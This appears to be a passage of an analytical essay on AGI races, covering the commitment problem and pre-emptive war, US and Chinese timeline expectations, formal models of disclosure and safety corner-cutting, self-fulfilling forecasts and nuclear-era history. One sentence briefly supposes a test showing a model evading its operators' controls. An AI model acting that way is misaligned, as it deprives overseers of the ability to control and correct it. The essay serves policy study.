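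A numerical example shows how the commitment problem works. Two equally strong states share something worth 100 a year for the next ten years. The winner of a war would keep all of it, but the fighting would do 200 worth of damage to each side. Fighting now is therefore worth 500 − 200 = 300 to each state, while sharing equally is worth 500, so they keep the peace.

If one of them will have AGI in a year, and with it a 90% chance of winning any war, it will then be able to demand everything. Its rival would expect to gain only 90 by fighting at that point, and would lose 200 in the process. The rival will therefore get at most 100 from peace, even if the other state gives up its whole share in the first year, whereas attacking at once is worth 300 to it. The stronger state could promise to continue sharing equally, which both would prefer to war, but nothing would force it to keep that promise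 once it had AGI.

Whether the weaker state attacks depends on its own forecast of when its rival will get AGI. Suppose the two states share equally in the first year and will continue to do so if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of it. The weaker state then does better by attacking if it thinks its rival has more than a 44% chance of getting AGI within the year. If it puts the chance at 60% and its rival puts it at 10%, the rival may see no danger of an attack and offer no concessions. The rival could say that it doesn't expect AGI soon, but a state about to get AGI would have good reason to say the same.

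The size and speed of the change matter too. If the weaker state's chance of winning a war fell only from 50% to 45% in the first year, the stronger one could just about avoid war by giving up its share for that year. Powell (2006) argues that one mechanism explains both preventive wars, which states launch to keep a rival from growing stronger, and pre-emptive attacks, where each side wants to strike first. He finds the same mechanism in disputes over anything that will affect future bargaining power. Disputes over AGI would plausibly belong in that last group, since AGI would itself be a source of power.

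*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's two reasons for war to superintelligence. It concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before a state builds it, mainly because of the commitment problem.

Fearon himself doubts the danger is so great. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to overturn nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, without being able to rehearse. Defenders could add decoys, disconnect their command systems from outside networks, or hide weapons where missile defences would not stop them. North Korea's nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion even though its economy is tiny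 compared with America's, and a nuclear state that reached AGI second would likewise keep its deterrent.

If Fearon is right, the example above exaggerates both the gain from AGI and the benefit of attacking. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so the losses from a war could be far greater than 200. If they were 500, a state would gain nothing by attacking, even if it was certain its rival would have AGI within a year. Fearon also points out that a brilliant weapon design still needs factories, trained people and thousands of decisions, which suggests that change would be slower and leave more time for bargaining. He concludes that the chance of AGI suddenly producing decisive weapons or overturning the balance of power is too low to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attacks. His main arguments don't depend on when AGI arrives, but he thinks shorter timelines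 could plausibly make panicked reactions more likely.

But leaders may not share his assessment. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what they believe AGI can do. Even if a disarming first strike is unrealistic, a state could attack first because it fears that a rival is about to become capable of one. Mueller suggests three ways to discourage this: protecting AI facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threatening to retaliate, and offering reassurance or a share of the technology. Threats of retaliation work poorly against sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

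The commitment problem therefore seems to apply better to covert sabotage than to open war. A deniable cyberattack on a data centre would harm the attacker much less than a war with a nuclear power, so a state might try one even if it were much less confident in its forecast. The attack could still lead to war if the victim traced it.

Agreements to hold back face a similar difficulty. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verification slows the race while AGI is in development but destabilizes the final stage, when a state might abandon the agreement and finish first. A state that expects its rival to do this has a reason to leave the agreement earlier.

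### Do Washington and Beijing expect different dates?

Many observers think Washington and Beijing have very different expectations about AGI. An essay from the newsletter High Capacity, reproduced on the site Personal Learnings, describes the idea that AGI could be close as a powerful influence on American policy and data centre spending. It says important Biden administration officials were among those who saw a race, and describes Beijing as strangely indifferent. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, by a blogger who has taken part in many discussions between Chinese, American and European experts, similarly reports that Americans debate the date of AGI and the "ultimate AI race" almost daily, while official Chinese statements are more cautious.

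The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of a two-sided race misleading, because China's strategy prioritizes long-term development while American companies pursue superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support in public rhetoric or the available evidence on investment for the idea that China is racing to AGI.

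ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, from early 2025, presents a debate between an invented sceptic and an invented believer. The sceptic notes that Beijing's "AI+" programme focuses on using AI across the economy, and quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang as saying that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The believer replies that this is diplomatic language meant to avoid alarming Americans. ChinaTalk thought the sceptic had the better case because there was no clear evidence that senior Chinese policymakers believed in short timelines, but warned that this could change.

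Other analysts read the evidence differently. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* describes AGI as a top priority in the Communist Party's technology planning, citing, among other examples, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with backing from the city government and the science ministry. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, treats DeepSeek's success as confirmation of a race to AGI and calls AGI a goal of both China's national government and its companies. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

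These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a government can want AGI without expecting it soon. It can fund an AGI institute for decades while believing the technology is a generation away. Nearly all the evidence that China is racing to build AGI concerns goals and spending, and none of it includes an official's estimate of how likely AGI is by any given date.

Researchers at Chinese companies have assessed their prospects of overtaking US developers. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI warned that the gap might be widening. These assessments don't show when either researcher expects AGI, since someone could give the same answer whether they expected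 it in 2028 or 2050.

There is more evidence on American expectations, but it comes mostly from companies and researchers, who disagree widely. It doesn't show that officials in Washington share one expectation, and those who talk about winning a race may have no particular date in mind. Much of the evidence on both countries also predates METR's November report, which led several forecasters to change their minds.

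Short timelines have probably had more influence in Washington than in Beijing, at least until 2025, but this is too uncertain to justify the confidence that a pause would require. An American official who found ChinaTalk's sceptic persuasive might still give Jamestown's account a one-in-four chance of being right. If that official took a Chinese AGI programme to mean that Beijing saw little danger, the resulting suspicion would be enough to start the race in the first example.

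## Is it safer for rivals to know how close each of them is?

Openness about progress is less clearly beneficial than openness about beliefs, since doubt about what a rival believes can start a race that neither side wants. A company that learns its rival is just behind may skip a safety test it would otherwise have run, while one that learns it is far ahead can slow down and still keep its lead. Results from formal models differ on which effect is larger, mainly because only some of the models include rivals' responses to what they learn.

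### Three levels of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds AI first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

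A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in ability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose two teams have full enmity (e = 1) and a capability range of 2, and at first neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety level, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team gave up 0.01 of its safety, its chance of winning would rise by half a percentage point, but it would add a percentage point of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss cancel, so both teams take every precaution, and the probability of disaster is zero.

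If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. A weak team takes more risk because it is unlikely to win by being careful, while a strong team takes less because it expects to win and a disaster would ruin its success. The stronger team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the probability of disaster is 1/3.

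When each team's capability is public, the leader still wins, but it must cut precautions until its rival has nothing to gain by overtaking it. With full enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the probability of disaster rises to 5/12, or about 42%.

The average hides large differences between pairs:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Disaster if each knows only its own | Disaster if both are public |
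|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 80% | 90% |

Public knowledge of how close each team is is much more dangerous when two strong teams are nearly level, and much safer when one is far ahead. It is more dangerous on average here because a lead of less than 1 is three times as likely as a longer one.

With other settings, the ranking can change:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
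|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Public knowledge of each team's progress can be safer than private knowledge when the teams are less hostile to each other and cutting corners gives them a bigger advantage. With five teams, the danger is high whatever they know, and secrecy hardly reduces it. This matters for AI companies because there are more than two serious competitors.

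### How a forecast can end the safest case

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to not knowing their own capability. Researchers knew what resources and knowledge they had, but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work, so they couldn't tell how much those resources would help.

Suppose a better forecast showed convincingly that AGI was near and would come mostly from computing power. A company with many chips would learn that it was a strong competitor, and one with few would learn that it was weak. In the example with two teams, this would raise the probability of disaster from zero to 1/3. If each company could also see how many chips the other had, the probability would be 5/12, as in the public case.

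A date alone wouldn't have this effect, because only differences in capability matter in the model. But forecasts usually come with reasons, and those reasons show which companies are well placed.

By 2026 it was too late to preserve this kind of ignorance. Companies can compare their released models on dozens of benchmarks, and they know how their own unreleased models score. They don't know how good their rivals' unreleased models are, so the practical choice is whether to keep internal progress private or make it public.

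### Far apart or close together

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score wins for certain, so even a tiny lead is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of the model but add luck. They consider two states, and if one performs better than the other by k (after subtracting what each gives up for safety), it wins with probability

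1 / (1 + e^(−mk))

The parameter m is called the decisiveness of the race. If two states are evenly matched and one gives up a tenth of its precautions, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62% when m is 5, or to 88% when m is 20.

Disclosure leads states to cut fewer corners on safety if they learn they are far apart, and more if they learn they are close. The first effect outweighs the second when the race is less decisive, because close rivals then gain less by cutting corners. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main numerical example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6, and safer when m is below that.

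Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to see a race as more decisive when they forecast fast, predictable progress. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was possible and of roughly how long it would take. Spending on the Manhattan Project then rose to 0.4% of US GDP, and the project went ahead with its first test although some of its scientists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

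Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness works best early in a technology's development and that secrecy is safer in the final stages. A confident forecast of short timelines could therefore make disclosure more dangerous than it would have been a few years earlier. The researchers also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress adds danger.

They illustrate the two effects with four historical cases:

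| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which led to no race | The missile race of the 1950s |
| Capabilities public | The space race after Sputnik | States that accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

Emery-Xu and colleagues' best argument for disclosure is the US-Soviet missile race, which they suggest credible disclosure might have prevented. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by saying that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In 1961 the US government learned that the Soviets had 4 long-range missiles, while the US had 40.

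Their own figures make this less convincing. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning the truth. Khrushchev also did not want to reveal his weakness. A rival's account of its own progress is of little use unless others can check it, and the rivals with the most to hide will be the least willing to allow checks.

A rival that learns it is behind may also take more risks instead of giving up. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, players chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a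 one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

Players tended to choose unsafe development more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. They were also more likely to choose it just after their opponent had. These patterns fit badly with the idea that a state will calmly drop out if it knows it is well behind. But Fernández Domingos and Han found them in exploratory analyses, after the data had failed to support the hypotheses they registered in advance. The effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of their two main specifications. All the players could follow the race, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been more careful without that information. Their unsafe choices also endangered only themselves, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

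### When rivals can respond

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses a safety level once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety work advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a company can at full speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company's AI stays within what safety work can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible, and the danger can grow as the gap between capability and safety widens.

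A company's profits grow at rate α from its own progress and shrink at rate β from its rival's. If g is the speed of safety work as a share of racing speed, the important limits on the danger are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

The lower limit is the growth each company gives up if both slow to the pace of safety work, and the higher limit is the growth a company gives up if it slows down alone.

In an invented example, α is 0.6, β is 0.2 a year, and safety work goes half as fast as racing. For simplicity, the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) is the same whenever capability is ahead of safety. If the hazard is below 0.2 a year (about an 18% chance of disaster in a year), permanent pacing isn't stable and the companies race. Between 0.2 and 0.3, racing and pacing can both be stable, as in a coordination game. Above 0.3, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not, because a company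 would gain by slowing down even if its rival didn't. If safety work went three-quarters as fast as racing, these thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.15, so faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain.

These results assume that each company can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if progress stays hidden until a company releases its model. A company that breaks a pacing agreement can then build up a lead before its rival notices. With the same invented numbers, and companies that discount future profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, their equations give these limits on the delay:

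| Hazard per year when capability outruns safety | Pacing is stable if progress stays hidden for at most |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Never stable |
| 0.21 | 4 months |
| 0.25 | 26 months |
| 0.3 or more | Any length of time |

Transparency matters most when the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint. It makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. In this version of the model, it is stable for both companies to race, no matter how short the delay is, so they would still need a way to coordinate on pacing.

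AI companies keep substantial progress hidden. The Indian Express reports that METR's report identified three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is visible only when its internal models are included. Fudenberg and Koh's model may understate the problem, because they assume that hidden AI earns nothing and endangers nobody until it is released. In reality, a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the unreleased model could cause harm inside the company.

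A little transparency can be worse than none. In their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that each company thinks its rival might be a fanatic who will never stop. Companies race until disaster strikes if they think this is likely, while rational companies almost always stop if they think it is unlikely. In between, both outcomes are possible, and faster detection can at first make things worse because a company that expects to find out fairly soon whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for confirmation. If both wait, neither stops. Once detection is fast enough, each can stop and expect the other to follow at once.

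### Why the models disagree

The models' results differ partly because they concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team learns how capable its rival is. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the most important thing a company learns is whether its rival has slowed down. Learning a rival's capability can make a company more or less afraid of it, while learning that the rival has slowed down gives the company a reason to slow down in return.

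The value of that evidence depends on whether rivals have time to react to it. If teams choose only once, information can only change how much risk they take, but if the race continues, the threat of retaliation can support restraint, as it does in Abraham and colleagues' model. Being nearly level has opposite effects in the two settings. It is the most dangerous position in Armstrong and colleagues' model when capabilities are public, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy the leader pauses at a suitable point to let its rival catch up, and the two then advance together.

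Neither model fits every stage of AI development. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line and no single prize, so a company always has future profits to protect. Someone who expects AGI within months, and expects the winner to take everything, faces a situation closer to the single choice in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A shorter timeline therefore weakens the case for disclosure unless detection also becomes faster.

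Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful results also depend on both companies agreeing about the danger and how far safety work has progressed. If they disagreed, a company that honestly thought it was keeping to a safe pace might seem to its rival to be cheating.

### Would a faster race bring clarity?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps wants more transparency but thinks AI should develop faster. In her chapter in Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do, what they intend and what would provoke them. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could be harder to judge than nuclear weapons because much of the progress is in private code and data, which satellites can't count as they can missiles. The longer this period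 lasts, the more chances there are for a fatal misjudgement.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect the world economy. If rival governments used similar methods and got similar answers, they would be less likely to misread each other. She suggests that states and companies could agree on common formats and tests for these simulations without sharing the systems themselves.

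Kreps's argument depends on what she calls a moderate level of transparency. Governments and leading companies would be able to see test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability, but not the full designs. Racing makes this kind of transparency less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race tends to promote secrecy, which makes public debate about the dangers harder. Kreps acknowledges that transparency creates a prisoner's dilemma of its own, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out if its rival doesn't do the same. She replies that even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake and could open up in small, verifiable steps.

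Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself is dangerous because competition makes companies cut corners. He notes that companies often give outside testers only days or weeks with a new model, but two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. Better safety processes explain some of the change, but he thinks competition also contributed. He adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did.

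Kreps's case for transparency is stronger than her case for speed. Shortening a confusing period leaves fewer chances to make a mistake, but also less time to correct one, and the shared simulations she hopes for would require governments to agree on methods in advance. Writing in 2025, she expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, and cutting a decade from that wait might prevent some crises. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, the wait is already short, and going faster would mostly take time away from safety work and diplomacy.

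Knowing where they stand would not necessarily calm rivals, either. Going by Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the United States and China would both have more reason to cut corners if a faster race made it clear that they were nearly level.

### What should developers publish?

Rivals form beliefs about each other's progress even when they keep it secret. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that merely believing a rival is months from AGI could destabilise international order, because "rivals will act on rumors rather than facts". Disclosure helps if rumours overstate a rival's progress. If the rival is months away, disclosure confirms the fear, and the effect of disclosing depends on whether the two sides have a way to slow down together.

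Evidence of danger seems the safest information to publish. If a test shows that a model evades its operators' controls, and each side knows the other has seen the result, each has more reason to hold back and to expect the other to do the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the result could raise both companies' estimates of the hazard enough to make pacing stable.

Disclosing technical methods is different from disclosing progress because it helps weaker developers catch up, and a closer race is often more dangerous. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's report, but the redactions also make the report less reassuring to rivals. Developers could partly solve this problem by letting trusted outsiders see the evidence and publish only their findings. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in companies could shorten how long internal progress stays hidden.

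Whether to publish exact comparisons of rivals' internal progress is a harder question. Without a pacing agreement, a company that learns it is slightly behind can do little except hurry. With one, companies could use the same figure to confirm that everyone was complying, or to notice early that someone wasn't. Leading American companies can already see from released models that they are close, so much of the information that might provoke them to race is already public. Hidden internal progress is probably the greater obstacle to restraint among them, which favours disclosure, but they would do better to agree on how to respond before exchanging figures.

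Washington and Beijing are unlikely to let each other's evaluators into their leading laboratories. Kreps proposes less intrusive checks, such as monitoring how much computing power and energy a developer uses and auditing its hardware. These could reveal a huge new training run without exposing how the model works, but they would be much less reliable for detecting better methods. A foreign government that watched only the scale of Anthropic's training runs might have missed the company's recent acceleration, which METR attributed mostly to AI's help with research.

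## Can a forecast cause the race or the restraint it describes?

A published forecast of AGI can affect how soon AGI arrives. If it convinces people that AGI is near, investors may pay for more data centres, which would bring AGI closer, while legislators may pass laws that delay it. Forecasters therefore have to predict how their audience will react as well as how the technology will develop.

Economists worried about this long before AI. In his 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who read a forecast may act in ways that make it false. Herbert Simon, writing in 1954 about the effect of polls on elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, writing about market prices, replied that a correct public forecast can still exist. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the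 theory of social predictions*, writes Grunberg and Modigliani's idea as

p = R(P)

Here P is the published forecast, p is what then happens, and R describes how people react. A forecast is self-consistent if p equals P, that is, if the forecast is still correct after people have read it and responded.

### Two worlds with the same forecast

Suppose that everyone believes a published forecast that gives AGI a probability f of arriving within five years, and consider two hypothetical worlds. In an "investment world", the forecast attracts money, and the true probability is 0.2 + 0.5f. In a "caution world", the forecast leads to regulation, and the true probability is 0.6 − 0.5f. The self-consistent forecast, which equals the true probability that results from it, is 40% in both worlds, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 and 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 both equal 0.4.

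A forecaster who ignores how people react to the forecast will publish the chance that would apply if nobody paid attention. In the investment world, the forecast is 20%, which is too low because publishing it raises the true chance to 30%. In the caution world, the forecast is 60%, which is too high because publishing it lowers the true chance to 30%.

Suppose the forecaster notices the error and publishes the new true chance, which changes it again:

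| | Investment world | Caution world |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 20% | 60% |
| Second forecast | 30% | 30% |
| Third forecast | 35% | 45% |
| Fourth forecast | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Fifth forecast | 39% | 41% |

The forecasts approach 40% from below in the investment world, and by alternating above and below it in the caution world. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same process in machine learning, where a company retrains a model on data that the model has influenced. For example, a bank might charge a customer higher interest because its model predicts a default, and the higher interest might then cause the default. The paper proves that repeated retraining converges if small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data and some technical conditions hold.

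The reaction can also be too strong for this to work. If the true chance in the caution world were 0.88 − 1.2f, a forecast of 40% would still be self-consistent. But revising a forecast of 50% would give 28%, then 54%, then 23%, each further from 40% than the last.

Real forecasters can't follow this procedure exactly, because nobody observes the true chance of an event that happens only once. Kokotajlo's run of earlier dates in 2026 would fit the investment world, but it has other possible explanations.

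Even a correct forecast of 40% doesn't show whether people respond to the belief that AGI is near with caution or with investment. For anyone who wants to delay AGI, convincing more people that it is near would help if the response is caution but backfire if it is investment.

### When no forecast is correct, or several are

The 1954 proofs assume that the reaction to a forecast is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. The true chance of the event can't be below 0% when the forecast is 0%, or above 100% when the forecast is 100%. If the true chance changes continuously as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal for at least one forecast.

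However, governments may react only when a forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose they will ban AGI development if the published chance of it exceeds 50%, and the true chance is 60% without a ban and 20% with one. No published forecast can then be correct, because any forecast up to 50% is too low, and any higher forecast triggers the ban and is too high.

Now suppose instead that governments start crash programmes if the published chance exceeds 50%, and that the true chance is 25% without the programmes and 70% with them. Forecasts of 25% and 70% are both self-consistent, so a trusted forecaster could make either accurate by publishing it.

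*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) offers a partial solution by showing that forecasters who choose at random between several predictions can be right on average, even if a small change in the forecast abruptly changes how people react. But forecasters have to learn which predictions to mix by observing many outcomes, and AGI will arrive at most once.

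Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. A government that races only because it expects its rivals to race is a tracker, and a group of such governments is in a coordination game. Palacio-Vera finds that trackers' expectations are self-fulfilling. If all trackers trust a public forecast, it can be correct even though nobody could have predicted the outcome privately, because publishing the forecast settles what everyone expects.

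He also points out how much Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know, including how far people will believe the forecast. This knowledge is probably the hardest requirement to meet for AI forecasts. Nobody has measured whether moving a forecast from 2030 to 2028 leads to more investment or more regulation, and it could well do both.

A correct forecast may not get the best score. Forecasters often measure accuracy by squared error, which counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the investment example, the self-consistent forecast of 40% has an expected error of 0.24. If the forecaster published 0% instead, fewer people would invest and the true chance would fall to 20%. That forecast would be wrong, but its expected error would be only 0.20 because the outcome would be easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes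 learning, which makes a prediction fit the world, from steering, which makes the world fit the prediction. Critics of AI forecasts often suspect the forecasters of steering.

### Four nuclear forecasts

The nuclear arms race is a useful test case because governments made forecasts about their rivals, acted on those forecasts, and later declassified many of the records.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
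| German bomb | From 1939, scientists in Britain and America feared that Germany would build one first | Germany never came close |
| Soviet bomb | General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected it to take up to 20 years; in July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 most likely | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 |
| Missile gap | In 1958 US intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years | It had 4 in 1961 |
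| Spread of nuclear weapons | In March 1963 President Kennedy feared 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 | Six countries had tested a bomb by 1975, and Israel probably had undeclared weapons |

Fear of a German bomb helped start the American programme. In a 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, Albert Einstein warned that a uranium bomb might be possible and hinted at German interest. Roosevelt set up a committee with an initial budget of only $6,000. The large programme came after a British study concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, so fear alone doesn't explain it, though it did motivate many of the scientists. Near the end of 1944, Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American work continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because of the German threat, was one of the few who left.

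German officials made the opposite forecast. By early 1942 the army had concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. This forecast helped to fulfil itself, because Germany then spent little on the research, which made an early bomb even less likely.

In 2026 more than 1,300 computer scientists called on the AI industry to slow down and the government to step in. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz describe this as a deliberate echo of Einstein's letter. That precedent isn't entirely encouraging, because Einstein's warning helped to start a weapons programme.

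Estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb may have made international control harder to achieve. Groves thought the Soviets lacked good uranium ore. In 1946 Washington proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. A government that expected to lose its monopoly within three years might have offered more. In *The Winning Weapon*, the historian Gregg Herken argues that American leaders relied too much on a monopoly they expected to last.

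But Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* that he would have wanted one whatever Washington offered. The forecast's role in the failure is therefore plausible but unproven. Officials also had better forecasts available. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped oversee the American project, thought a capable country could catch up in three or four years. The early Soviet test had a clearer effect than the forecasts, contributing to Truman's decision in January 1950 to pursue the hydrogen bomb.

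During the missile gap debate, intelligence agencies described what the Soviet Union could build if it tried, and politicians, including Kennedy in his 1960 campaign, treated this as what it would build. By September 1961 a new estimate had lowered the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, yet most of the American build-up came afterwards. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that better information about Soviet plans would have allowed a smaller arsenal. This is strong testimony from the person responsible, but it doesn't explain why the building continued after the correction. In *Politics and Force Levels*, Desmond Ball emphasises pressure from the Air Force and Congress. The historian Lawrence Freedman similarly argues in a Bennett School (2026) anthology on AI that domestic pressures can lock states into arms races as much as real strategic need does.

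Kennedy's forecast is the one most likely to have led to restraint. He said nuclear weapons would spread "unless we are successful", and he used this conditional forecast to argue for a ban on nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that August, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Fewer countries built weapons than he had feared, but this doesn't show that his warning was the cause. China's first test in 1964 gave the existing nuclear powers another reason to act. Some countries also held back because they had an ally's protection, came under American pressure, or thought a bomb would cost too much. Kennedy may also have overestimated how many countries wanted one.

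The German and missile cases suggest that correcting a forecast may not reverse its effects. By the time the forecasts were corrected, both programmes had money, staff and political support that no longer depended on the original fear. If an AGI forecast started a crash programme, revising the forecast later might not end it.

### What does talk of an AI race do?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) makes a similar argument about AI rhetoric. It examines the dangers of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, such as neglecting safety and making conflict more likely. It accepts that the narrative reflects real changes, including competition for a small number of researchers and China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI, but suggests describing AI development in ways that encourage cooperation. *Killer Apps* (CNAS, 2019) likewise argues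 that the arms race narrative misidentifies the dangers of AI and adds new ones.

The narrative could cause a race through the same suspicions as in the earlier models. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) argues that presenting AI as a contest between "us" and "them" wins government support in the United States but gives China a reason to compete. Edemilson Paraná makes the same argument in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a guest column in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. If each country assumes that its rival will exploit any restraint, he writes, both will think it rational to accelerate. American restrictions then encourage China to become self-reliant, and China's progress convinces Washington that it needs more of them.

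The evidence that this has happened is mostly indirect. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents how companies have used claims of a race with China. According to a New Yorker report it cites, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models, so the veto doesn't show that the China argument worked.

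Transformer's most direct evidence of an effect in China is an anecdote. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of America's AI Action Plan, which describes a race for global dominance, made it much harder for people in China to argue for safety rules. If others had the same experience, the rhetoric weakened the Chinese advocates whom American supporters of restraint would most want to help.

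Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that American companies are racing one another and use the prospect of a Chinese victory to oppose regulation. If so, less talk about China would remove one of their arguments for speed, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete with each other. Lawfare similarly objects that framing AI development as a race makes every policy choice a zero-sum sprint, though it accepts that American superiority in AI has some benefits.

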